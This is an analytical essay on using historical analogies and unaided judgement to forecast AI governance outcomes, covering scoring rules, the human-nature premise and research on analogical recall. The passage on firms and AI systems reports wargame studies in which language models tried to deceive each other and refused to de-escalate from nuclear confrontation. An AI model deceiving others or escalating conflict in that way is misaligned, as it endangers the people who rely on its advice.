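# Historical analogy and unaided judgement in forecasting AI governance

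## What is forecast, by which methods, and how accuracy is scored

A historical analogy is an inference that a present case will turn out as a past case did because the two are alike in relevant ways. People who forecast AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties, company rules and other arrangements by which people try to control artificial intelligence, often make such inferences. They draw on the nuclear arms race, the treaties that limited it or the spread of electricity to predict what will happen with AI. Researchers have run experiments, mostly outside AI, to test whether using analogies makes forecasts more accurate than the judgement of experts who follow no method. People who draw analogies between eras often justify them by saying that human nature stays the same, but it is not obvious that this premise is enough to support the inference.

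The answers matter because analogies already influence AI policy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, observes that people justify the governance they propose by what they think AI is like. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Others wanted a moratorium on some AI research, much as scientists had once called for a halt to genetic engineering experiments. By September 2026, a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, proposed prison terms of up to 20 years. Those terms resemble the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). That month, a contender to lead the United Nations also compared AI regulation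 to that of nuclear weapons, according to the title of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A legislator who expects AI to develop as nuclear weapons did will back different measures from one who makes the incompatible forecast that it will develop as the internet did.

### Four kinds of outcome

An AI governance outcome, as the term is used here, is a checkable event or quantity relating to the control of AI. A forecast that AI will be "well governed" is too vague to score. To make an outcome checkable, the question writer has to fix a date and specify in advance what evidence will settle the answer (the resolution rule). The outcomes fall into four kinds, and the table gives a sample question for each, as a forecaster might write it in December 2026.

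| Kind of outcome | Question | Resolution rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a legislature or company | Will the United States enact a federal ban on developing superintelligent AI by 31 December 2028? | Yes if the president has signed such a bill, or Congress has overridden a veto, by that date. A temporary pause does not count. |
| Agreement between rival states | Will the United States and China have a working channel for AI incidents by 30 June 2027? | Yes if both governments have publicly confirmed that it is in operation and have named the office at each end. A plan does not count, nor does a statement by one side. |
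| Compliance with a rule | On 31 December 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all have a public summary of training content, as the EU AI Act requires, for their newest general-purpose model on the EU market? | A checker, named in advance, visits each company's website that day. One missing summary makes the answer no. |
| Measured effect of a policy | With US controls on chip exports in place, by how many months will China's lag in AI change between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027? | The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score on a benchmark named in advance. |

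A question's wording can decide how it resolves. A US bill expires if it has not passed when its Congress ends, and the Congress sitting in December 2026 ends in January 2027. A question tied to the current superintelligence bill's number would therefore resolve as "no" within weeks, even if the next Congress passed an identical text.

Agreements between states are harder still to define, as the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026 showed. A forecast that the two countries would reach an agreement on AI there would be correct according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, describe a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement, only with plans for an incident line. The two governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House expected it to meet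 by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, puts the meeting in November, so a session in October would have satisfied only the American wording. On 17 November it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which is why the rule in the table requires a named office at each end.

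Compliance needs its own question because companies may ignore a law after it passes. Historical parallels that help forecast whether a law will pass do not necessarily help forecast whether companies will obey it. A policy's effect is the hardest outcome to check. Vermeer notes that the US Commerce Department restricted exports of AI hardware to preserve the American advantage, so China's lag is a natural thing to measure. But the lag might have grown or shrunk without the controls. The question in the table covers only how much the lag changed, not the cause. A stricter version would name a study in advance and have forecasters predict its estimate of how much the controls changed the lag.

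### Unaided judgement and the disciplined use of cases

A person who forecasts by unaided judgement has a description of the situation but no method to follow. Most people forecast most things this way, and researchers use it as the standard of comparison. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes experiments in which experts read accounts of real conflicts, each at most two pages long and accompanied by a list of possible outcomes. Experts in the unaided group received no instructions on how to forecast and chose the outcome they thought would occur.

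In casual analogy, a forecaster thinks of a precedent, judges it apt and reasons from it without following a procedure. Green and Armstrong suspect that people who work this way stop searching once they find one analogy that supports their forecast. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's decision to approve an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The officials judged Milford Haven, in Britain, to be the most comparable site and looked no further. Stewart and Leschine pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. One wreck does not prove the Maine decision wrong, but it does show that a short record was weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents.

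The structured analogies method applies a set procedure to the same mental act. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the target case (the present situation whose outcome is in question), and state how each one turned out. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers by a fixed rule. If the experts follow the same steps but make the final forecast themselves, the method is called semi-structured analogies.

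Reference classes and base rates are a more statistical way to use the past. A reference class is a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as the same kind as the target, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that illustrates both. Kahneman was on a small team designing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and he asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such work to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of those teams had eventually given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this all along but had no reason to think about it until Kahneman asked. The project took eight years. Here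 the reference class is the earlier curriculum projects, and the base rate of giving up is about 40%.

Experts without a structured method also think of past cases. Green and Armstrong cite Breuning's finding that a third of the testimony at a Senate hearing on the first US development aid programme rested on analogies, and Khong's conclusion that most of the early decisions of the Vietnam War came from forecasts that officials had derived from analogies. An expert on strikes who reads about a new strike can hardly set aside the ones they remember. The experiments therefore compare a disciplined use of history with an undisciplined one. If the structured forecasts do better, the gain measures what listing, rating and a fixed rule add. If they do no better, precedents might still be valuable, because both groups could already have been drawing on them.

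### Three measures of accuracy

When experts pick one outcome from a list, researchers can count the percentage of correct choices. That percentage means little unless it is compared with chance, which depends on the number of options. Green and Armstrong gave three options for whether a supermarket chain would accept a manufacturer's novel plan for selling appliances, so a guesser would be right one time in three. They gave six for how a sit-in by protesting artists would end, which lowered the odds to one in six. Across their eight conflicts, chance averages 28%. Deciding which option was correct also took some judgement, since real endings seldom match a prepared option exactly. Five people who knew what had happened rated the options, and the one with the highest median rating counted as correct.

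When one answer to a yes-or-no question is much more common than the other, the base rate is a fairer benchmark than chance. A coin flip is right half the time, but a forecaster who always predicted that a bill would not become law would do far better, with no insight into any particular bill.

A second measure is the average error relative to a benchmark. For choices from a list, Green and Armstrong take the error to be the percentage of forecasts that were wrong, and compute

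error reduction = [(100 − *A*) − (100 − *B*)] ÷ (100 − *A*) × 100,

where *A* is the percentage correct under the benchmark and *B* the percentage correct under the method on trial. Take invented figures: the benchmark is right 30% of the time and the method 51%. Wrong forecasts fall from 70 in a hundred to 49, so the error reduction is 30%, although accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. Against a benchmark that was right 40% of the time, the same forecasts would show a reduction of only 18%. A reader therefore needs to know whether the benchmark was chance or unaided judgement before making anything of the number.

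The same idea works for quantities, where the error is the distance between the forecast and the truth. If China's lag in AI grows by 2 months, a forecast of 5 months is off by 3 and a benchmark forecast of 8 is off by 6. The ratio of the errors is 0.5, a reduction of one half. Researchers average over many forecasts because a single one can be accurate by luck.

Forecasts stated as probabilities are scored with the Brier score, because neither of the previous measures suits them. The Brier score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5, which claims no knowledge of the answer to a yes-or-no question, scores 0.25 either way.

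Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the forecaster cannot control the second. For events that happen 60% of the time, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.40. Real differences between forecasters can look small. On these events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose stated probabilities match how often the events occur, scores only 0.01 better than someone who always says 0.5.

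Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. Suppose that one in twenty bills of some kind becomes law. A forecaster who gives every such bill a probability of 0.05 will average 0.0475, which looks excellent but reflects only the base rate. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

Scores are also not always on the same scale. Some researchers add the squared gaps for both the event and its absence, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question and makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses that form for a large forecasting tournament. In its example, a forecaster who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, roughly the middle of the field. The same record scores 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1.

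### Predicting, suggesting and persuading

People also use analogies for purposes that cannot be scored for accuracy. One is to suggest what might go wrong, which institutions could be built, and which questions to ask. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars often use nuclear history in this way, and that doing so does not require the two technologies to be closely alike. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a lesson about transparency from the history of oil and tobacco companies, which misrepresented critical data while lawmakers still had an early chance to act. The report states explicitly that it is not suggesting that AI companies share those motives or that AI will follow the same trajectory.

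People also use analogies to persuade. *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, describes how they shape policy agendas and court cases. In copyright suits over image generators, plaintiffs have called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Some critics say a better comparison is an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work, which would put the training outside copyright law or make it fair use. The survey also cites a 2011 experiment on how much metaphors sway people. Most participants favoured law-and-order policies whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus", but those given the "virus" metaphor leaned more towards public-health measures. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) blames the failure of AI policy on an "analogy trap", the habit of picturing AI as an instrument, but then offers its own analogy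 of AI as an actor in society.

One comparison can serve all three purposes. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the planned incident channel to a nuclear hotline. An official might use that likeness to make a modest arrangement sound momentous. A planner might use it to ask who will answer at each end, and in what language. A forecaster might infer that the channel will be working within months, because the Washington-Moscow line was working within months of the 1963 agreement to build it. Only the forecaster's inference can be given a Brier score, though the planner's question may be worth asking even if the new channel never opens.

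## The premise that human nature does not change

In 1963, the Washington-Moscow line was working within months. A forecaster who therefore expects the same of the incident channel between Washington and Beijing assumes that something connects 1963 with 2026. Many writers have thought that human nature provides this connection. The uniformity premise is the claim that human nature is the same in all times and places. People often use it to justify recurrence thinking, the view that similar kinds of events happen repeatedly in history, so the past is a guide to the future.

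### The premise in its classic texts

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the premise its best-known statement in *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748). He held that the same motives always produce the same actions, and that ambition, avarice, vanity, friendship and a few other passions lie behind everything people have ever done. He therefore advised anyone curious about how the Greeks and Romans felt and lived to study the French and the English. He called records of wars and revolutions "so many collections of experiments", from which a student of politics can derive principles much as a physicist does. Hume's most convincing examples, though, are predictions about immediate situations that the forecaster knows in detail. A prisoner on the scaffold is as sure that the guards will not release him as that the axe will cut, and a purse of gold left on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon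 will be gone within the hour. Forecasters seldom have such detailed knowledge about a treaty that nobody has yet negotiated.

More than two centuries earlier, Machiavelli, in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, had applied the premise to forecasting. He argued that a diligent student of the past can easily foresee the future of any republic, because all cities have always had the same desires and passions. He gives two cases as evidence. After 1494 Florence lost Pisa and other lands and fought an expensive war over them. The public blamed the war and its taxes on the ten magistrates in charge, and let their office lapse. The war went on, Florence lost Arezzo as well, and the people restored the Ten. In ancient Rome the people had blamed a run of wars on the consuls, the chief magistrates, and replaced them with tribunes who held the same power, but eventually brought the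 consuls back. The cases match closely, but Machiavelli knew how both ended when he compared them, and he mentions no city that abolished a war office and benefited. Because he chose the two cases for their similarity, a forecaster cannot use them to estimate how often the pattern holds.

A later chapter of the same work repeats that human passions stay the same and so have the same effects, though training makes people express them differently from place to place. It adds that each nation keeps its own character for centuries, which also helps with prediction. Florence once paid an emperor 100,000 ducats to set out against Milan and another 100,000 when he reached Italy. He took both payments, got as far as Verona and went home. On this view, the Florentines would have known not to trust him if they had read how the Gauls took the Etruscans' money for a war on Rome and then refused to march.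 But this advice depends on a supposed difference between peoples, so the premise that human nature is uniform cannot support it.

Readers often trace the premise back further, to Thucydides, the Athenian general who wrote an account of the war of 431–404 BCE between Athens and Sparta. In *On the writing of history*, he hoped that his work would help people to interpret the future, which "in the course of human things" must resemble the past. *Escaping the Thucydides Trap in Political Commentary* points out that he literally wrote "the human thing", a vaguer phrase than "human nature", which translators often use. He also did not explain the war by human nature alone. He thought its real cause was the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta.

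*Polybius Book 6.2-11, 43-57*, part of a second-century BCE history of Rome's rise, also describes a mechanism. One-man rule develops into kingship and then decays into tyranny. Nobles overthrow the tyrant and found an aristocracy, which decays into oligarchy. The people overthrow the oligarchs and found a democracy, which decays into mob rule until a new master appears. The decay begins each time with the founders' children or grandchildren, who have no memory of the abuses the founders ended. They grow up with power or freedom and stop valuing the restraint that went with it.

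Hahm (1995), in *Polybius' applied political theory*, argues that Polybius's theory had the practical purpose of explaining and predicting historical events. Polybius admitted that a forecaster might get the timing wrong but thought that an unprejudiced one would very seldom be mistaken about which form of government came next. However, a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, because the predicted government could still arrive later. Polybius also described Sparta as an exception. Its lawgiver, Lycurgus, combined kingship, aristocracy and democracy so that each kept the others in check, and by his account liberty lasted longer there than in any other state on record. If human nature was the same in Sparta as elsewhere, the constitution must have made the difference, and Polybius called a state's constitution the chief cause of its success or failure.

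Uniform human nature is only one of several grounds for expecting events to recur. G. W. Trompf's *The Idea of Historical Recurrence in Western Thought* (1979), a history of beliefs in recurrence from antiquity to the Reformation, lists it alongside the views that history moves in cycles, fluctuates, or re-enacts and revives earlier ages. Some writers only collected striking parallels between events, which requires no theory of human nature. The philosopher Poseidonius blamed the loss of Rome's old virtues on the removal of its rival Carthage. His explanation depends on Rome's strategic situation, and a forecaster could look for the same effect wherever a state loses its main enemy.

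### What the premise leaves open

Let the outcome *O* of a political episode depend on the dispositions of the people involved (*D*), the institutions they act through (*I*), the technology available to them (*T*) and the strategic situation they face (*S*):

*O* = *f*(*D*, *I*, *T*, *S*).

Here *f* stands for whatever causal process leads from those conditions to the result. The uniformity premise holds *D* fixed. To carry an outcome from an old case to a new one, a forecaster needs

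*f*(*D*, *I*₁, *T*₁, *S*₁) = *f*(*D*, *I*₂, *T*₂, *S*₂),

and having the same *D* on both sides does not guarantee that. The other three factors must also match, or make no difference, or differ in ways that happen to cancel out.

A single change in circumstances can reverse a result. In an invented example, a government gains 1 unit if it breaks a treaty unnoticed and loses 3 if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 1 − 4*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.25. When inspectors catch one violation in ten, the expected gain is 0.6 and the government cheats. When satellites catch six in ten, it expects to lose 1.4 and complies, even though its officials are just as greedy and cautious as before.

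Hume made the same point in *A Dialogue* with two rivers. The Rhine flows north and the Rhone south because the ground slopes differently, although both rise in the same mountain and are subject to the same gravity. One of his human examples is an Athenian father who left his newborn child to die, and who would have said that he did it out of love, to spare the child a life of poverty. A forecaster who knew only that Athenian parents loved their children would have predicted that the father would keep the child.

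Machiavelli himself described two cities where similar motives led to different political results. He wrote in *History of Florence* that in both Rome and Florence the nobles wanted to command and the people did not want to obey. In Rome the two sides argued and then settled the matter with a law that opened the highest offices to the people. In Florence the struggle ended only when many leading citizens were dead or in exile, and the victors wrote laws for their own benefit. Rome's military strength grew out of its quarrels, while Florence's disappeared. A forecaster who used Rome as the precedent for Florence would have correctly predicted the conflict, but not how it ended or how it affected the city's laws and military strength.

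Machiavelli's explanation is that the two peoples had different aims. The Romans wanted to share office with the nobles, and the Florentines wanted to shut the nobles out. A defender of the premise can reply that the motives therefore differed, so the case does not contradict Hume's rule that like motives produce like actions. This defence works, but it makes the premise less useful to a forecaster. If "the same motives" means something as specific as the terms on which a faction wants to share power, a fixed human nature does not ensure that two eras have the same motives, and the forecaster needs other evidence to find out whether they do. If it means something as general as ambition, two eras may well share it and still end in opposite ways.

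Changed circumstances do not guarantee a changed outcome either. In the same chapter, a group of Florentine citizens urges the government to act against the city's factions and to blame past disorders on the times, not on the nature of the men. The emperor had lost his hold on Italy and the pope was no longer a threat, so the citizens expected better laws to succeed. The government gave 56 citizens the power to reform the city, but they neither ended the old factions nor prevented new ones, and a more dangerous party soon emerged. The reformers had noticed real changes in the strategic situation but had not shown that those were the changes that mattered.

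### Recurrence without a fixed human nature

Events can also recur for reasons that have little to do with human nature. The best-known example in international politics is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Suppose that two states want only to be safe, but neither can be sure of the other's intentions and no higher authority can enforce promises between them. If one buys weapons to protect itself, the other becomes less safe and buys weapons too. Both end up poorer and no more secure. This pattern comes from their incentives, so a theorist would expect it between Greek cities, modern states or any other parties in that position. Graham Allison's much-debated "Thucydides Trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power confronts an established one, is a structural claim of this kind.

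This account does assume that the parties want to survive, but that is much less than assuming that human nature never changes. A forecaster needs to know only that these particular parties care about their safety and respond to threats, which can be checked from their behaviour. This leaves open whether people have always been the same. The parties need not even be people, so long as they pursue their own security in the same way.

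The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico went further and argued that history repeats itself even though human nature changes. In his *New Science*, first published in 1725, nations pass through an age of gods, an age of heroes and an age of men, and may then fall back and begin again. People in each age have different minds as well as different laws. The earliest think in myths and images, and abstract reasoning comes late. Vico's scheme is consistent, whether or not it fits the evidence, so someone can reject the uniformity premise and still believe that history repeats itself.

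### Objections from custom, context and new knowledge

Hume allowed that people differ in character, prejudice and opinion, and he thought that custom and education, which "mould the human mind from its infancy", explain why manners vary between ages and countries. When people acted out of character, he looked for a hidden cause. A kind man who gives a rude answer may have toothache, and a clock that a peasant would say just often goes wrong may, as a clockmaker knows, have been stopped by a grain of dust. These allowances make the premise more believable, but they also make it harder to use in forecasting. If an agreement modelled on an old success collapses, a believer can always suppose that there was a hidden cause, but a forecaster has to state a probability before any such cause is known.

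Hume was more sceptical still about politics. In *Of Civil Liberty*, he suspected that the world was too young for anyone to establish many lasting general truths about it, since people had less than three thousand years of experience. One of his examples was Machiavelli's claim that a weak prince who relies on one capable minister will lose his throne to him. Ministers had by then governed almost all the princes of Europe for nearly two centuries, and none had taken the throne. Hume thought Machiavelli had gone wrong by generalising from the violent governments of antiquity and the small, disorderly states of Italy. Similarly, the ancient critic Longinus had concluded from the experience of Greece and Rome that the arts flourish only under free governments. Hume's counterexamples were Florence under the Medici, Rome under the popes and, above all, royal France.

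Hume then forecast that public debt would endanger free governments more than absolute ones, because an absolute prince can declare bankruptcy whenever he likes. Within fifty years a debt crisis had helped to bring down the French monarchy, while parliamentary Britain went on borrowing. Hume's reasoning about motives was sensible enough, but he underestimated how much a default would harm a king who needed to borrow again.

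German writers of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, among them Johann Gottfried Herder and Leopold von Ranke, held that each age has its own values and that a historian must understand it in its own terms. G. W. F. Hegel argued in his lectures on the philosophy of history that each period's circumstances are so peculiar that statesmen must decide from within them, and that a general principle recalled from the past is no help under the pressure of events. R. G. Collingwood's *The Idea of History* (1946) argues that Hume mistook the outlook of eighteenth-century Europeans for human nature, and that a science of mind built on that outlook could describe regularities only within one historical period.

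If every period were unique in every respect that mattered, no one could learn anything from precedent, including that statesmen never learn from history. Historians who insist on context still compare revolutions, and they need general words such as "revolution" to do so. The objection is serious when a forecaster applies a rule from before a large change in custom or institutions without checking whether the rule depended on them. It has less force over short spans of time. A forecaster who uses the fate of last year's AI bills to predict this year's need not worry much about a broad change in outlook.

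In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper argued that no one can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no one can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He reasoned that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because knowing it would mean having already discovered it. He still accepted forecasts that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, which economists make routinely. His argument is also compatible with assigning a rough probability to an event six months away, when little new knowledge may have had time to take effect. In the notation above, he showed that *T* can change in ways nobody foresees, even if *D* never does. This matters more when the forecast is longer or the technology is moving faster.

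### How much dispositions vary

Whether dispositions are the same everywhere is partly an empirical question, and one way to study it is the ultimatum game. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. But university students in industrial countries typically offer between 40% and 50%, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

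*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reported results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half, which fits a local custom that accepting a large gift creates a debt. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperation outside the family.

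No society behaved as a theory of pure self-interest predicts, which gives Hume some support, and the link with markets and cooperation is an example of the influence of custom, which he allowed for. But average offers varied much more than researchers had found among students, and a forecaster who had studied only students would have missed that variation. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, argued that this is a general problem. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. Their review found differences even in perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while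 San foragers of the Kalahari were hardly fooled.

These findings undermine a strict form of the premise, but they have limited bearing on AI governance. The officials who negotiate over AI come from large market societies, which differ less from one another in how people play the game than the Machiguenga differ from the Lamalera. These officials also act through ministries and under instructions, while the players decided for themselves how to divide a day's wages with a stranger.

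### Firms and AI systems as actors

Hume's list of passions describes people. An AI developer's managers have these passions, but the company also has a charter, investors and a board, and a new owner can change its aims within weeks. When the company decides what a widely used model will refuse to do, it sets a rule for users in many countries, much as a regulator might. A forecaster who treats the company as a small state should ask which features of states the precedent relied on. A company has no army and answers to no electorate, but it can go bankrupt or move its headquarters abroad.

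AI systems are a harder case, because their dispositions come from training and developers can alter them from one version to the next. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated the decisions of such teams in the same scenario. Their choices agreed considerably at a high level, but individual actions differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it decided at once or first wrote out a discussion between the players. Those discussions contained little real disagreement. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although one would expect such traits to matter a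 great deal among people.

The models in that experiment are far behind those of late 2026, so its results are a poor guide to how closely a current system would match the experts. Newer models are not uniformly cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and tried to deceive each other, as human strategists do. But none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and they showed little of the taboo that has kept governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne had no human teams play the same game, so the comparison with humans relies on the historical record, in which leaders had far more to lose.

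People still make the decisions that settle most questions about AI governance. Legislators vote on bills, presidents sign or veto them, governments ratify treaties, judges interpret the law, and executives and boards approve a company's safety rules. Human precedents remain relevant to these decisions even if an AI system drafted the briefing, though its advice can change the result. Rival governments that consult similar models may come to share the same blind spots, whereas Kennedy's and Khrushchev's separate circles of advisers did not. There is much less human history to draw on when forecasting what AI agents will do when they act without human approval, such as when they detect and answer a cyberattack within seconds.

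### The weaker premise that analogy needs

A historical analogy requires that the causes of the old outcome be present in the new case, with nothing new strong enough to override them. This is a weaker assumption than that human nature is the same in all times and places, because it concerns only two cases and allows them to differ in anything that did not contribute to the old outcome. Human dispositions matter only if they were among the causes. The assumption is also easier to test, since a forecaster can list the supposed causes and look for each of them.

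The Washington-Moscow hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two leaders came close to nuclear war while some of their messages took many hours to arrive. Both governments had a recent scare and an obvious problem that a teletype link could fix. They signed the agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by the end of August. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable crisis over AI, and slow messages are not their main difficulty. The hotline's quick installation is therefore weak evidence of how soon they will agree on who staffs a channel and how to respond to an alert.

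## How past cases are recalled, matched and turned into a forecast

When two rival governments plan an emergency line, a forecaster easily recalls the 1963 hotline. The forecaster then has to match the parts of that case to the present situation and decide how much weight to give its outcome in the forecast. The forecaster can make mistakes at each stage.

For example, a forecaster might try to predict whether the United States will, by the end of 2028, enact a federal law requiring developers to get approval before releasing the most capable AI models. Many people would think first of nuclear technology or the internet. Congress has also had to decide whether new drugs, aircraft and medical devices need approval before sale, and those cases have more in common with the question than with AI itself.

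### What comes to mind

Gentner and Rattermann (1991), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested recall and judgement separately on the same stories. Thirty students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read 32 short stories, of which 18 mattered for the experiment. About a week later they read 18 new stories, each resembling one of the old ones in a particular way, and wrote down any old story that came to mind. They then rated each pair from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well a reader could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

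In one original story, the small country of Bolon conquers its neighbour Salam and then offers it to warlike Mayonia in exchange for being left alone. Mayonia overruns both, because Bolon is too busy holding Salam to resist. Some students later read an analogy with different characters but the same chain of causes, in which a frightened boy catches another boy and offers him to a bully, who robs them both. Others read a surface match, also about countries, in which the frightened country proposes its deal before attacking anyone, and attacks only after its victim hears of the deal and seeks protection. The rest read a story that shared only individual events with the original.

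The surface matches reminded students of the original story 78% of the time, compared with 44% for the analogies. Yet the same students rated the analogies sounder, at an average of 4.40 compared with 2.80 for the surface matches. Stories that shared only events scored lowest on both measures, at 25% and 2.74. The stories that students recalled most readily were therefore often ones they considered a poor basis for a conclusion.

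A second experiment, with 36 other students, added stories that shared both the kind of character and the chain of causes. These prompted recall 56% of the time, against 53% for surface matches, 12% for analogies and 9% for shared events alone. Similar characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, and a similar chain of causes by about three. Gentner and Rattermann also applied a stricter test: whether students remembered a distinctive final detail that had no counterpart in the new story. Surface matches had only a small advantage on this test in the first experiment, but a large one in the second.

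A story in *Analogy and Similarity* (Rattermann and Gentner, 1987) shows how surface resemblance can spoil a prediction. A hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In a second story, which resembles the first on the surface, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a similar promise, and he uses them on a bolt to shoot her down. In a third, which is analogous to the first, a country offers to sell computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises to leave it in peace. Someone who recalled the hawk story while reading about the eagle would expect the wrong ending. The hawk story would be more useful for predicting what happens between the two countries, but fewer readers would think of it.

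People use a good precedent much more often once somebody points it out. Gentner and Rattermann describe experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which people were asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without destroying the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people solved the puzzle unaided, and about 30% did after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% succeeded. Most of those who failed without the hint had remembered the story but had not thought to use it. Similarly, a forecaster asked about AI may never think of the 1938 drug law, yet see its relevance at once when a colleague mentions it.

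### Familiar wars and irrelevant likenesses

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich found that irrelevant similarities can change what people recommend. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science students advised on an invented international crisis. Incidental details, such as whether refugees fled in railway boxcars or small boats, recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War details favoured intervention more. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The samples were small, but the effect appeared even though the coaches had experience in the sport they were judging.

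Khong argues in *Analogies at War* (1992) that the American leaders who escalated the Vietnam War in 1965 used analogies to work out what kind of conflict they faced and what might succeed, as well as to justify their decisions. Those who compared Vietnam to Korea could expect American troops to save the South. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalation and warned of another Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 battle that ended France's war in Vietnam.

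The political scientist Robert Jervis argued, as Mumford (2015) summarises in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, that policymakers favour events they experienced themselves, events that marked their generation and the last war their country fought. Mumford adds events that everyone knows, such as the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. None of these reasons has much to do with how well a case fits the present situation. Mumford also argues that since 2001 politicians have increasingly chosen analogies to serve an ideology. If so, the precedent a senator cites in a speech about AI may be poor evidence of what the senator expects to happen.

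People who agree on a precedent may still match its parts differently. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, surveyed students in the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War. The survey asked them to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler, and to say which leader or country from the Second World War corresponded to each of the others in the Gulf War. Of the 42 students whose answers met the researchers' criteria, 21 matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of the Second World War. Another 13 chose Churchill and Britain, and only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with the other country. Both popular answers are coherent, but they suggest different forecasts. Britain declared war when Germany invaded Poland, whereas the United States stayed out until it was attacked.

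Spellman and Holyoak also review evidence that the split between recall and matching is only partial. Shared causes can help people recall a case, and surface features can distort how they match it. But once people have a case in front of them, they are fairly good at ignoring similarities that did not affect its outcome.

### Whether experts recall better cases

A common reply is that these experiments tested students on unfamiliar stories, and that experts working in their own field see past the surface. Bearman, Ball and Ormerod, in *The Structure and Function of Spontaneous Analogising in Domain-Based Problem Solving*, recorded 32 management students and 32 management academics discussing business cases in groups, without telling them to use analogies. The academics produced 34 analogies in 6 hours and the students 48 in 19 hours. In both groups, 73% of the analogies involved relations,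 such as one thing causing another, and not just similar objects or attributes.

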